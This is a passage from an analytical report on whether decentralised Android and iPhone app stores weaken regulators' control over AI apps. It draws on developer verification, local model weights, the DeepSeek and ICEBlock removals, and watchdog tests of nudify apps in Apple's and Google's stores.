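| Main benefit | A listing in Google Play and access to its catalogue | One-tap installs and background updates |
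| Devices | Those that use Google Play | Those with the second quarterly update of Android 17, or later |

The Registered App Stores programme suits a company like Aptoide better than a federated store. F-Droid might be able to register its main repository if it could afford the fee, since free software licences allow it to distribute the apps there. But it could not promise that every repository its users add has permission to distribute its apps, and it could not submit those apps to Google. To register, a federated client might have to give up user-added repositories or leave them with the slower installation process.

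If the programme succeeds, it could move Android users towards stores that have a known operator and something to lose. This would help regulators by making it easier for a government to find someone to give an order to, but Google would not be checking these stores for compliance with AI rules.

### Apple's closer check

Apple has a stricter version of the same control. In the European Union, where the law requires Apple to allow other marketplaces, apps from those marketplaces still need Apple's notarisation before anyone can install them.

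Notarisation uses automated scans and human reviewers, as Apple's ordinary app review does, but applies fewer rules. It checks for malware and threats to privacy and security, and that the app works and matches its description. Each marketplace decides for itself about matters of taste and most kinds of content.

A reviewer at Apple may look at the app itself, whereas Google's verification service receives only a package name and a key. A reviewer who confirms that a photo editor does what its description says could also ask it for a nude image. Apple also has no equivalent of Google's advanced flow for installing unapproved apps. A federated store on the iPhone could let users add any number of repositories, but each could offer only apps that Apple had signed.

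On iPhones, control has largely moved to the operating system, though Apple doesn't currently use notarisation to enforce general rules about AI. On Android, this control is weaker and easier for users to switch off.

### Could a regulator add an AI condition?

Developer verification checks a developer's identity and does not review what their apps do. Google has compared it to an airport's identity check, which is separate from the screening of bags, and says the programme collects no information about an app's content or functions. The developer of a nudify app could therefore register under their real name and pass.

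In Kraakman's terms, verification makes Google a bouncer for apps it doesn't distribute. Anyone willing to show identification can pass the current test, but the same system could support other tests, some much easier to add than others.

The simplest measure would be an order to block a named app. Google's service already looks up each app by its package name and key, so it could presumably refuse an app whose registration Google had withdrawn. Google expects to take roughly this action against developers who spread malware. Suppose Brazil's authorities found a nudify app in an independent repository after the rollout had reached such sources. Google could block new installs and updates in Brazil, whoever ran the repository, and refuse further registrations from the same developer. The developer would then need another person's identity, or users willing to go through the advanced flow.

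Google can probably apply such an order in one country at a time. It has already started verification in four countries and excluded others, and it uses the country of a person's Google account to decide whether they can use registered stores. Europa Press notes that someone on a long trip abroad might lose the features of those stores as a result. If the rule depended on location instead, a user might escape it by crossing a border.

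Blocking apps by name works only after someone has noticed them. To act earlier, a government could require developers to declare at registration whether their app generates images of people and what safeguards it has. This would be cheap, and any false declaration would be tied to a real name. It would do little to deter developers in countries that would not cooperate, and it would not reveal anything a developer chose to hide.

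A full content review would catch more, but it would turn an automated check into something like app review for all of Android. Google would have to examine the AI features of millions of registered apps and repeat the work for updates. It could limit the review to apps that declare an image generator, but then it would again depend on developers answering honestly.

Competition law might restrict all of these. Donato's rulings concern obstacles that Google places in front of rival stores, and at the August hearing he called the extra banner "friction… that has no purpose whatsoever". That remark isn't a legal test, but it suggests that an obstacle with a clear safety purpose would be more likely to be allowed. Google still charges rival stores for security reviews and limits how much malware they can carry. A ban on nudify apps that applied equally to Google Play and its rivals would be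 easier to defend than one that mainly affected the rivals.

It would also matter who imposed the condition. If Google decided on its own to extend its content policies to rival stores, Epic or Aptoide could argue that Google was regaining the control the court had taken away. If Congress required every operating system provider to block certain apps, Google would be obeying a law that also bound Apple. If that law conflicted with the injunction, Google could ask Donato to change the injunction. He might not agree to everything Google wanted, because he has repeatedly expressed scepticism about its settlement with Epic.

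The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which opened the iPhone to other marketplaces, lets Apple take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the device and its users' security. Malware checks clearly qualify. A ban on fake nude images protects the people in the pictures, who may not be users of the device, so Apple would probably need a separate law to justify it.

### Devices beyond these controls

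Google delivers verification through Google Play services, a set of background programs on certified devices. It covers phones running Android 7, released in 2016, or later. Devices without Google's software don't have the check. They include Amazon's Fire tablets, most Android phones sold in mainland China, and phones whose owners have installed an operating system without Google's software. A manufacturer or a government could build a similar check for them, but a regulator would have to deal with each supplier separately.

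In most countries, few people would replace their phone's operating system to get a nudify app when they could use the advanced flow or ADB. But uncertified devices are common in some countries, such as China, where a rule that relied on Google alone would miss most phones.

Desktop computers leave a larger gap. Windows, macOS and Linux all let people run programs from outside an official store. Windows and macOS may warn about a program from an unknown developer or refuse to open it at first, but the user can normally override this in a minute or two. Linux generally has no central check on who wrote a program.

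This matters especially for AI because many programs that run open-weight image models are made for desktop computers with powerful graphics cards. Someone who can't install a local-model app on a phone may be able to run a more capable model on a home computer.

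## The case that app review never controlled model weights

People who run an open-weight model on a home computer usually download the weights directly from a model host, so no app store has reviewed them. On this view, a regulator loses little control over weights when stores are decentralised, because the central stores never controlled them. In the formula above, *r*, the fraction a store refuses, would then be zero for weights, and so would the loss.

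The claim that app review never controlled model weights is fairly clearly right for desktop computers. Phones are a harder case because running the weights on a phone requires an app, which normally goes through review.

### How a local-model app gets its model

The core of a local-model app is an inference engine, the code that carries out a model's calculations. Many developers use llama.cpp, a free engine that runs on phones and computers. The developer builds the engine into the app, so the store reviews it with the rest of the app. The weights can be added after that review, and the user can often choose them.

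After installing a chat app of this kind, the user opens a list of models and picks one, and the app downloads the file from a model host over an ordinary web connection. The engine reads the model's structure from the start of the file, then loads the weights into memory. When the user types a question, the engine turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer, to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation.

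A reviewer may have tried the app with one small, well-behaved model. The next day a user can load a model that refuses nothing, and the engine will run the same code with different weights. If the app also lets users import their own model files, even a developer who carefully chooses which models to offer doesn't control everything the app will run.

Users can also change what an existing model does by adding an adapter, a small file that adjusts the model's weights. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, the adapter holds two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, for each large weight matrix *W* that it changes, and the engine uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 16 columns wide and *A* is 16 rows high, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Someone could therefore turn a general image model into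 one that makes nude images by adding a file much smaller than the model.

### File formats and sizes

Some weights files can contain more than numbers. Files made with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, have often used Python's pickle format, which can include code that runs when a program opens the file. Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid this danger. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape and number type of each block of weights, followed by the numbers. GGUF, the format llama.cpp reads, combines the weights with other information the engine needs, such as the model's vocabulary.

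Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation makes the file smaller by storing each weight less precisely. One simple 4-bit method divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block a scale. It stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7, which the engine multiplies by the block's scale to get an approximate weight. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 3, and the engine reads it back as 0.3. The model loses some accuracy, but the file shrinks to little more than a quarter of its original size.

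For a model with 8 billion parameters (roughly, weights), the arithmetic is:

8 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 4 billion bytes, or about 4 gigabytes

A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the file to 4.5 gigabytes. The table does not include this extra half bit.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
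| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |

The engine normally must hold the weights and its working data in memory. A recent phone with plenty of memory can run the 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, while the 70-billion-parameter model needs a powerful computer. The last row is the size of R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

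### Do weights count as code?

Both major app stores restrict what an app may download after review, but neither mentions model weights in those rules. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* forbid apps from downloading or running code that "introduces or changes features or functionality of the app". This rule also covers notarised apps, so it applies to iPhone apps from other marketplaces.

Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a safetensors file, because all the instructions are in the engine that Apple has reviewed. But the rule's apparent purpose is to stop an app from turning into something reviewers never saw, and new weights can change an app as thoroughly as new code can.

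Two of Apple's other rules support the literal reading. One allows an app to download "additional resources" that it needs when it first opens, if it states the size and asks the user. The other applies only to the Mac App Store, and bars apps from downloading code *or resources* that add functions or significantly change what reviewers saw. That wording could easily cover weights, and Apple could have used it for the iPhone too, but so far hasn't. The Mac rule achieves little, since Mac users can get the same kind of program elsewhere.

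Apple's guideline revision of 8 June 2026 left the general rule on downloaded code unchanged, according to the changes listed by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. But Apple may not need new wording. It has recently resisted "vibe coding" apps, which write software from a user's description. *Apple is pushing back on 'vibe coding' iPhone apps*, a blog post by the developer tharunpkarun, reports that no Apple rule names such apps and that reviewers apply the existing rules on downloaded code to them. Reviewers could presumably stretch the same rules to cover model weights.

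Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy is worded more narrowly. It bars apps from downloading executable code from anywhere except Google Play, and gives three types of Android program file as examples. It exempts code that runs in an interpreter or a virtual machine, as long as the code doesn't let the app break Google's other policies. Ordinary weights aren't executable code in this sense, but a pickle file that contains instructions is a less clear case.

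### Rules about what the app produces

The stores have more control over weights through their rules on output. Under Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy, an app that generates content must prevent its AI from producing material Google prohibits and let users report offensive output without leaving the app. The policy has no exception for models the user downloaded.

Google's guidance on the policy lists examples of violations, including sexual deepfakes made without consent, malicious code and apps meant mainly for sexual gratification. Google exempts apps that only summarise documents, and productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as email. A chat or image app with a choice of models would get neither exemption.

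A developer who lets users load any model file can't promise what the model will produce. They could add a second model that checks each image before the app displays it. But if a user reports someone else's model, the developer can do little except take it off the list.

Apple has a comparable rule for chatbots and plug-ins that aren't built into the app. The developer is responsible for them and must filter objectionable material, provide an index of what is available and restrict anything above the app's age rating. Apple doesn't say whether a downloaded model counts as a chatbot. If it does, an app that accepts any file could hardly provide a complete index. The age restriction also applies to notarised apps, but the filtering duty doesn't.

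Apple has more control over apps that use the models built into its operating systems. AI Productivity's *Apple's Updated Developer Agreement Sets New Rules for On-Device AI* reports that these apps must have "reasonable guardrails", and that Apple can require developers to keep their adapters compatible with its models. Apple supplies these models' weights itself, so it can also decide how to train them.

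A store could go further and restrict which files local-model apps may load, by requiring each app to check a file's cryptographic hash against a list. A list of banned files would be nearly useless, because anyone can quantise a banned model again and get a file that behaves almost identically but has a different hash. A list of permitted files would block these altered copies, but it would remove much of the reason to use such an app.

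All this weakens the claim that *r* is zero on phones. Apple and Google could control which weights people run in reviewed apps, even if they currently do little to control them. If they did, decentralised stores would matter for weights, because a developer could use an F-Droid repository to publish a version of the app without the list.

### Models that change after review

An app that uses a remote model avoids review in a different way, because the developer can change the model or its filter on the server without sending the store an update. The developer can just as easily rewrite any hidden instructions that the server adds to each request. If the developer rents the model from another company, that company may change it without the developer noticing.

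Apple tells developers to keep their servers running during review so that reviewers can try the whole service. It also bans hidden features and requires developers to describe anything new in specific terms in their notes for reviewers. But developers write those notes when they submit an app or an update, and they can change what runs on their servers without submitting either. To catch such changes, Apple would have to keep retesting approved apps or wait for complaints.

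Reviewers have a similar problem with personal data. Apple requires apps to get explicit permission before sharing such data with third-party AI. A reviewer can check that the app asks for permission, but can't see what happens to the data once it reaches the server.

### The action against DeepSeek

DeepSeek offers its models both as a service and as weights. Its chatbot app sends users' messages to servers in China, while the model and its code are freely available, as the German data protection site datenschutz notizen noted in an article on Italy's ban. In 2025 several governments acted against the service.

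Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China, and gave it 20 days to reply. By the next day the app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, although it still seemed to work for people who already had it. On 30 January the Garante imposed an immediate limit on the processing of Italian users' data by the two companies behind the chatbot, according to its announcement in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

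DeepSeek's app disappeared from the stores in Italy before the regulator had issued an order, so the stores were not enforcing one. According to the lawyer Adriano D'Ottavio in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, DeepSeek said that it had itself withdrawn the app. Italians could still reach its website.

Germany is a better test of the app stores, which refused to act. On 6 May, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending Germans' data to China, meet the legal conditions for sending it, or withdraw its app from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. The Edge Singapore (2025) reported that Kamp decided against a fine because she couldn't have enforced it in China. Gatekeeper liability is meant for cases like this, where the offender is abroad and penalties can't be enforced.

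On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The office of the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) said in a press release that the companies had to review the notice promptly and decide whether to block the app in Germany. South Korea, Taiwan and Australia were also acting against DeepSeek by then, according to The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025).

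By August, Google had said it didn't intend to remove the app, and Apple hadn't answered, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both companies eventually refused, according to *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection. The commissioner planned to file a complaint against the refusals under Article 20 of the Act and, if that failed, possibly to seek dispute settlement under Article 21.

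The same two companies had kept TikTok out of their American stores for weeks after the president suspended enforcement of the ban. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Congress had threatened them with enormous penalties, whereas Kamp had sent a notice that left the decision to them. Central control of a store is of little use to a regulator that can't compel the store to act. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* criticises Kamp's use of Article 16 because it could make Apple and Google near-judges of complicated privacy disputes and leave an app illegal in one EU country but acceptable in another.

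In Italy, the Garante restricted what two companies could do with Italians' data, and in Germany, Kamp's notice concerned an app. Neither measure was directed at the weights, so anyone in either country who had already downloaded a DeepSeek model could go on running it. This hardly matters to privacy regulators, because a model on the user's own computer doesn't need to send data to China. It would matter a great deal to a regulator that objected to the model's output, such as malicious code, because the same weights could produce it in any compatible program.

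Even so, for most people the weights were not a practical substitute for the app. At 4 bits per weight, R1 takes up about 336 gigabytes. DeepSeek also published smaller models that fit on a laptop, but they are less capable.

Italy's competition authority got further by dealing with DeepSeek directly. PYMNTS reported that the authority was concerned that users weren't properly warned about hallucinations, the false statements chatbots make, and closed its case after DeepSeek accepted binding commitments. According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, DeepSeek agreed to translate its terms into Italian and to show an Italian banner in conversations about sensitive subjects such as medicine or law. DeepSeek can make such changes to its own service no matter where people got the app, but they won't appear when someone runs the weights in another company's program.

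### Why controlling apps may still work

Even if stores can't control weights, controlling apps may prevent most casual misuse, because most people presumably use finished products and never handle a weights file. To make a fake nude image with a local model, someone has to find a suitable model, work out which quantised version their device can run, download a few gigabytes and perhaps add an adapter. A nudify app only requires them to upload a photo and tap a button, so someone acting on a whim is much less likely to set up a local model than to use an app.

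The developer of that nudify app may well have started with open weights and put them on a server. No store reviewed the weights, but a store can still refuse the app built on them. Open weights often reach casual users only after someone has turned them into a product, which gives a regulator something to act against. But the product can also be a website, which needs no store's approval.

The size of the gap depends on what share of misuse attempts involve weights that people run themselves. In the earlier example half of them did, which halved the share of attempts the store blocked. If 5% did, the share blocked would fall by only a twentieth.

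The true share is hard to measure. Local models can run offline, so their use often goes unobserved. A model host can count downloads but not users, since one person may download ten versions of a model, an automated system may fetch the same file every day, and a single copy may pass between many computers. Even an accurate count of local users would include many people with harmless purposes, so it would be little help in estimating how many wanted to make something prohibited.

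The effort of obtaining a model is also likely to fall. A local-model app can already let users choose a model from a list, which makes the app look rather like a model store. Apple bans store-like collections of other developers' apps, extensions and plug-ins, but its rule doesn't mention models. Whoever compiles the list has some power over casual users, since anyone unwilling to find the file themselves wouldn't get a model that was left off.

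## The case against relying on a private gatekeeper

The positions so far differ on how much control a regulator loses when app stores are decentralised. Many free-software and digital rights groups think regulators should lose some control, because these groups don't want one company to decide which programs people can run. In August 2025, Google announced developer verification, which gave them a specific plan to oppose.

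People in this debate often conflate two objections to relying on a private gatekeeper. One is that its control is weak, because wrongdoers can get round it. The other is that its control is illegitimate, because no company should have such power, or at least not without legal limits. Evidence for one objection doesn't support the other. If Google stopped every nudify app but also blocked lawful apps whenever a government asked, its control would be strong but illegitimate. A store that acted only on court orders might be legitimate but stop very few harmful apps. A regulator who thinks the control is weak should look for a better one, while a regulator who thinks it is illegitimate should hesitate to use it even where it works.

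### The open letter to Google

Marc Prud'hommeaux, the F-Droid board member who called verification a choke point, launched the Keep Android Open campaign in October 2025. *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026), the campaign's open letter to Google's leaders, asks the company to drop mandatory registration for apps distributed outside Google Play, discuss Android's security openly with developers, civil society and regulators, and commit to keeping its commercial interests out of its role as platform provider.

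It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* counted 56 signatories to the letter, from 19 countries, and the number passed 60 by late April 2026. They include the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Free Software Foundation, the free-expression group Article 19, the Tor Project, and companies such as Proton and Brave. F-Droid, IzzyOnDroid, the Guardian Project and Obtainium, which all have a direct interest in the outcome, also signed. Aptoide isn't among the 54 names on one copy of the letter. It already makes developers prove they own their apps, so registration would probably affect it less.

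The signatories object mainly to Google extending its authority to apps it doesn't distribute. They warn that Google could "completely disable any app it wants to, for any reason". F-Droid puts certified devices at more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). A developer who loses a Google Play account today can still publish elsewhere. Under the full programme, losing registration would remove the normal way of installing the developer's app on nearly all Android devices outside China, whichever store carried it.

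The signatories also criticise Google's existing app review as opaque and inconsistent, with few chances to appeal, and expect the same faults in registration. They worry about volunteers, humanitarian groups that need to release an app quickly, and activists in countries that treat their work as a crime. Google acknowledges that developers in countries under sanctions can't register, because the law forbids it to do business with them. It won't run the checks on phones in comprehensively sanctioned countries, so these developers could still reach users at home, but users abroad would have to take the slower route to install their apps.

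The signatories consider Android safe enough already. It isolates apps from each other, warns users who install from outside a store, and scans for malware with Play Protect. They note that users can turn Play Protect off, which suggests the signatories object less to central checks that people can refuse.

### Why a safety control attracts other uses

EFF argues that any gate built to control apps will tempt governments to use it against whatever they dislike. It says governments and private parties would also want to see Google's database of developers. Its example is someone who writes a virtual private network (VPN) app, which hides a user's internet traffic from the local network, for dissidents in a country that prosecutes such work. Today that person can publish the app without telling Google who they are. If they had to register, the government could ask Google for their name as well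 as for the app's removal.

In *Google is turning Android into a walled garden monopoly* (2026), Osservatorio Nessuno, an Italian group that signed the letter, says it would rather have laws against the harmful conduct itself, and suggests a Europe-wide ban on spyware. The group accepts that a ban wouldn't end the crime, but says it would protect people's rights whatever any one company decided. Applied to nudify apps, this approach would punish those who offer them and those who use them on real people, without involving the phone's operating system.

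Central control also increases the effect of each mistake. If the only store wrongly rejects 2% of lawful apps, nobody can get those apps. If people can use any of three stores, and each independently makes mistakes at that rate, a lawful app is unavailable only when all three reject it, which happens to 0.02³ of lawful apps, or 8 in a million. But having more stores also makes harmful apps easier to get. If each of the three independently refuses 80% of harmful apps, all three refuse only 0.8³, or about 51%, so almost half are available in at least one store.

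These illustrative figures depend heavily on the stores being independent, and large stores may not be. In October 2025, Apple and Google removed the same kind of app on the same day.

### The removal of ICEBlock

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people anonymously report sightings of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents and receive alerts about agents nearby. On 2 October 2025, Justice Department officials acting at the direction of Attorney General Pam Bondi asked Apple to take it down, according to Fox Business' *Apple takes down ICE tracking apps after pressure from Bondi DOJ*. Bondi described the request as a demand. Apple removed ICEBlock and similar apps that day. Reuters' *Apple removes ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration* (2025) called this a rare instance of a removal at the US federal government's demand.

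The Justice Department said ICEBlock could put agents at greater risk of assault. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department’s Urging* (2025), Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about "safety risks". It didn't describe the information, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it justified the removal. The app's developer said he was determined to fight and that "capitulating to an authoritarian regime is never the right move", according to 404 Media's *ICEBlock Owner After Apple Removes App*.

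This case strongly supports EFF's argument. Apple had built its review to protect users, and the executive branch used it to get a whole group of apps withdrawn within a day, without waiting for a court. By contrast, Berlin's data protection commissioner had sent Apple a formal notice about DeepSeek a few months earlier, and Apple eventually refused to act on it.

Google removed similar apps for what it said were policy violations. It said the Justice Department hadn't approached it, so it may have decided independently. Either way, developers couldn't turn to the second large store. An Android developer could still have published such an app in an independent repository, but American iPhone users had no comparable option. Once verification covers every source, that developer would have to register with Google or send users through the advanced flow, Google's slower route for installing unregistered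 apps. EFF also fears that Google could give the names of such apps' developers to the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department.

The case doesn't establish that ICEBlock was harmless. If the app did put agents in danger, there was a reason to act quickly. The US Constitution bars officials from coercing a company into suppressing lawful speech, but it is hard to tell coercion from persuasion when the company says it was enforcing its own rules.

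### Generative AI apps in China

Apple's removal of AI apps from its Chinese store was closer to ordinary regulation. On 1 August 2023, two weeks before new rules on generative AI took effect, it withdrew more than a hundred ChatGPT-like apps, according to Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. One of them, ChatGAi Plus, had been ninth on the store's chart of paid apps. Apple told developers they had to comply with rules, in force since January, on "deep synthesis", a Chinese legal term for AI-generated media and text. Among other things, developers needed a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

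Unlike Bondi's demand, China's licence requirement came from published rules. A licence also counts as a safety condition here, so the Chinese government used the store as other regulators hope to, and got quick results. But China's rules on generative AI also restrict political content, and Apple's store can enforce those restrictions as efficiently as it can enforce an age check.

The developers had trouble finding out what they had done wrong. Apple's notice said the apps contained content that was illegal in China. According to TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023), a source close to the regulators blamed how the apps collected and used data, and expected their return to take a long time. Many of the apps appear to have relied on ChatGPT, which Apple said lacked a proper licence, as Gizmodo reported. Illegal output, careless handling of data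 and a missing licence would each require a very different fix.

Spark, an app from the large Chinese company iFlytek, disappeared with the others and was back the next morning. iFlytek said it had updated the app. A company with lawyers and contacts in government can presumably recover from a mass removal faster than the developer of a small app like OpenCat, which was also removed. One example can't show that Apple or the regulators favoured big companies.

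Apple had already removed VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017 under another licensing rule. Fortune (2017) reported that one provider, ExpressVPN, reminded customers that they could reach a foreign App Store by using a foreign billing address, and that its apps for Windows, Android and Mac were still available. The iPhone workaround depended on Apple tolerating it, as Americans later found with ByteDance's Chinese apps. The other devices were a safer fallback because Apple didn't control what people installed on them.

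### What a regulator could reply

A law against the people who build and misuse harmful tools works only if someone can identify them and bring them to court. Berlin's commissioner turned to the app stores because a fine against DeepSeek would have been unenforceable in China. Users are often easier to reach. For example, a pupil who makes a fake nude image of a classmate lives nearby, and the victim may well know who did it. But punishing that pupil leaves the app available to the rest of the school.

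The critics' case also contains some tension. They want the law to pursue wrongdoers instead of controlling software, but the police can't pursue an anonymous developer, and Google's registration would supply a name. The critics would answer that dissidents' names would go into the same database. Keep Android Open also argues that malware authors can register while independent developers and dissidents often can't. If that's right, verification would do little to stop criminals while obstructing everyone else, and the two claims about the chokepoint would both be true. The argument is plausible because a criminal can use a stolen or borrowed identity, but the campaign gives no figures. Google argues that verification would at least slow scammers down.

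Victims benefit from fast removal. Suppose 2,000 people a day install a nudify app, and a hearing takes 30 days. If the store has to wait for the result, another 60,000 people will install the app in the meantime. A government could instead let the store remove the app temporarily, provided a court confirms the removal within a few days. This would protect victims reasonably well, though it would do some harm to lawful developers. An app that warns people about nearby events is of little use to them if it is restored weeks later.

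The law can also limit how a gatekeeper uses its power. It could require a written order from a named authority, make the store tell the developer which rule the app broke, and provide an appeal to someone outside the company. The EU's Digital Services Act already contains some protections of this kind. Under such rules, Bondi would have had to state a legal basis for removing ICEBlock, and the developer could have challenged it. The Chinese developers would at least have known what to fix.

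Fair procedures would have done little else for the Chinese developers, because an honest appeal body would still have applied the licensing rules. So even if Apple and Google behave perfectly, people who fear bad laws as well as arbitrary decisions have a reason to want stores that no single government can control.

A regulator elsewhere should worry more about this if its rule creates new power. Apple's Chinese store already obeys Chinese law, so a Brazilian order against a nudify app on the iPhone gives the Chinese government no new power. Google's developer verification does create new power, because until now Google had no register of the developers who avoid its store. China would gain little from that register, since most Android phones there lack Google's software, but governments in countries where nearly every Android phone is certified by Google would gain much more.

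Governments also disagree about how much control the stores should have. The EU recently fined Google €430 million for restricting app distribution in breach of the Digital Markets Act, according to *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026). The European Pirate Party (2026) argues that developer verification breaches the same Act.

### Google's answer and its concessions

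Google replied to early criticism in September 2025 with a blog post, *Let's talk security*, promising that sideloading would remain. heise online's *Google clarifies* pointed out that the post didn't address the concerns F-Droid had raised a few days earlier. By August 2026 Google had published no formal reply to the open letter. Its fullest answer is in its FAQ, where it says it respects developers' privacy but must balance it against users' safety. Developers who want to stay anonymous can use a limited account or rely on users who have turned on the advanced flow.

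Google announced the advanced flow in November 2025, along with a smaller concession, the limited account. It also left independent repositories out of the first phase of enforcement, but still plans to include them in 2027. It has not dropped mandatory registration, which was the letter's main demand.

Limited accounts don't help F-Droid, because it could hardly arrange an authorisation for each device. Techdirt explains that F-Droid has no user accounts and deliberately doesn't track its users, so it doesn't know how many it has.

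The advanced flow is a more serious answer, and it contradicts the campaign's claim that there is "no opt-out". Keep Android Open counts ten steps, starting with seven taps on the phone's build number, and sees them as a way to make people give up. Its better objection is that Google controls the flow. The flow runs through Google Play services, which Google can update without changing Android, so Google could lengthen the 24-hour wait or remove the option without asking users. A government that objected to people installing unregistered apps could press Google to do either. Google could promise never to tighten the flow, but the European Pirate Party wants a written commitment that sideloading will stay "frictionless", which Google couldn't give without dropping the wait.

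## How well central review catches prohibited AI apps

Central control burdens lawful developers, so it matters how well it protects users. Nudify apps are a fair test because both large stores ban them. Google Play prohibits apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank. Until October 2026, Apple relied on broader bans on pornographic and "just plain creepy" material.

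Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, found four AI apps in Apple's store in 2024 that looked like harmless photo editors, but their makers advertised them on Facebook and Instagram as a way to "delete" women's clothing.

### Searching the stores

The most systematic evidence comes from the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group openly critical of big technology companies, which checked Apple's and Google's app stores three times in 2026. Its first report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, came out on 27 January. The researchers searched each store for words like "nudify" and "undress", and also tried dozens of apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC. They gave each app an AI-generated photo of a clothed woman and asked it to undress her or, if it was a face-swap app, to put her face on a naked body. They used only free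 features, but also counted some apps whose home screens advertised templates for making such images.

On 21 January, 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store met the group's definition, and 38 of these were in both stores, making 64 different apps. Many did nothing to block requests to undress someone. DreamFace, which had more than 10 million downloads, turned a photo of a woman in a café into a topless video after a two-sentence request. Bodiva, an iPhone app, removed a woman's clothes when the researchers tapped a template called "Show Off Body". Bodiva launched in February 2025, so either Apple missed the feature for 11 months or the developer added it later.

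Apple said it removed 28 of the apps (the group counted 27) and warned other developers that theirs could be removed too. Google removed 31. Each company removed more than half of the apps the group had found in its store. These removals are stronger evidence that apps broke the rules than the group's count, because the companies had no reason to exaggerate.

The Tech Transparency Project used a stricter method for its April report, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. It searched for seven fixed terms from new accounts and tested the first ten apps each search returned. Of the 46 different apps in Apple's results, 18 could undress women or show them in very little clothing, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's.

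The stores also promoted some of these apps. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advert for a nudify app, and Apple's suggested search terms led the researchers to nine more. Google's suggestions led to only two, but Google Play showed adverts for an app with a template called "AI remove clothes". After the group and Bloomberg News shared their findings, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

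The 40% figure is a share of search results, so it doesn't measure how often app review fails. It does show how easily a user could find a working app. If four of ten results work, a user who tries three at random has an 83% chance of finding at least one.

The group's definition is broad, however, and includes apps that refuse to show nudity but will put a woman in a bikini. Kindroid, a chatbot app that did this, replied that swimwear isn't sexual content "under any standard definition". A lawyer for Reface, a face-swap app the group had identified in January, said Google had investigated the app and found that it complied with every policy. A regulator enforcing a ban on fake nudes would count fewer apps than the group did.

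### Test accounts for a 13-year-old

The Tech Transparency Project also tested age limits in its October report, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). It set up four accounts for a 13-year-old boy in the United States, two with Apple and two with Google. One account in each pair kept the default settings. The other had parental controls that limited it to apps rated suitable for 13-year-olds and required a parent to approve every download and purchase. The researchers searched for 14 terms from each account and tested the first 15 apps returned.

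Both stores now blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", and Apple also blocked "AI NSFW". In April, several of these searches had led directly to nudify apps. More general terms like "AI video generator" and "AI photo editor" still led to them, and the four accounts had access to 135 nudify apps between them. As in the earlier reports, the definition was broad. The tally included apps that could add bikinis or lingerie, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026).

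With parental controls on, the Apple account could still download 24 of the apps and the Google account 51, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守？* (2026). The difference doesn't prove that Apple's review is twice as good, because Google allowed one more of the search terms, so the researchers could test up to 15 more apps there.

The controls failed largely because both companies base age ratings on what developers tell them. One face-swap app was rated for ages four and up but had an advert showing oral sex. The researchers subscribed to it from a 13-year-old's account, and the linked parent account got no notification. A parent asked to approve a download might see only a photo editor rated for young children.

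These ratings cast doubt on the idea of making developers declare, when they register with Google, whether their apps generate images of people. Some developers already give misleading answers to stores that review their apps, and they would have even less reason to be honest with a service that only checks their identity.

Apple removed 25 of the apps while the research was under way and Google removed six, as 商傳媒 also reports. Google said it had suspended apps that broke its rules and had restricted related search terms. Three days after the researchers asked Apple for comment, Apple announced an explicit ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rules on hidden features.

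The removed apps still worked on the test phones, as delisted apps usually do. A teenager who had installed one before Apple or Google removed it could have kept using it at school.

### What the download totals count

The download and revenue totals that the group published with each report are estimates from AppMagic, an analytics firm. Apple doesn't publish download counts for individual apps, and Google Play shows only rounded ones, so analytics firms generally use statistical models based on apps' store chart positions and real figures from some developers.

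| Report | Different apps | Downloads | Revenue | Average downloads per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 64 | 705 million | $117 million | 11 million |
| April | About 38 | 483 million | $122 million | 13 million |
| October | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | 41 million |

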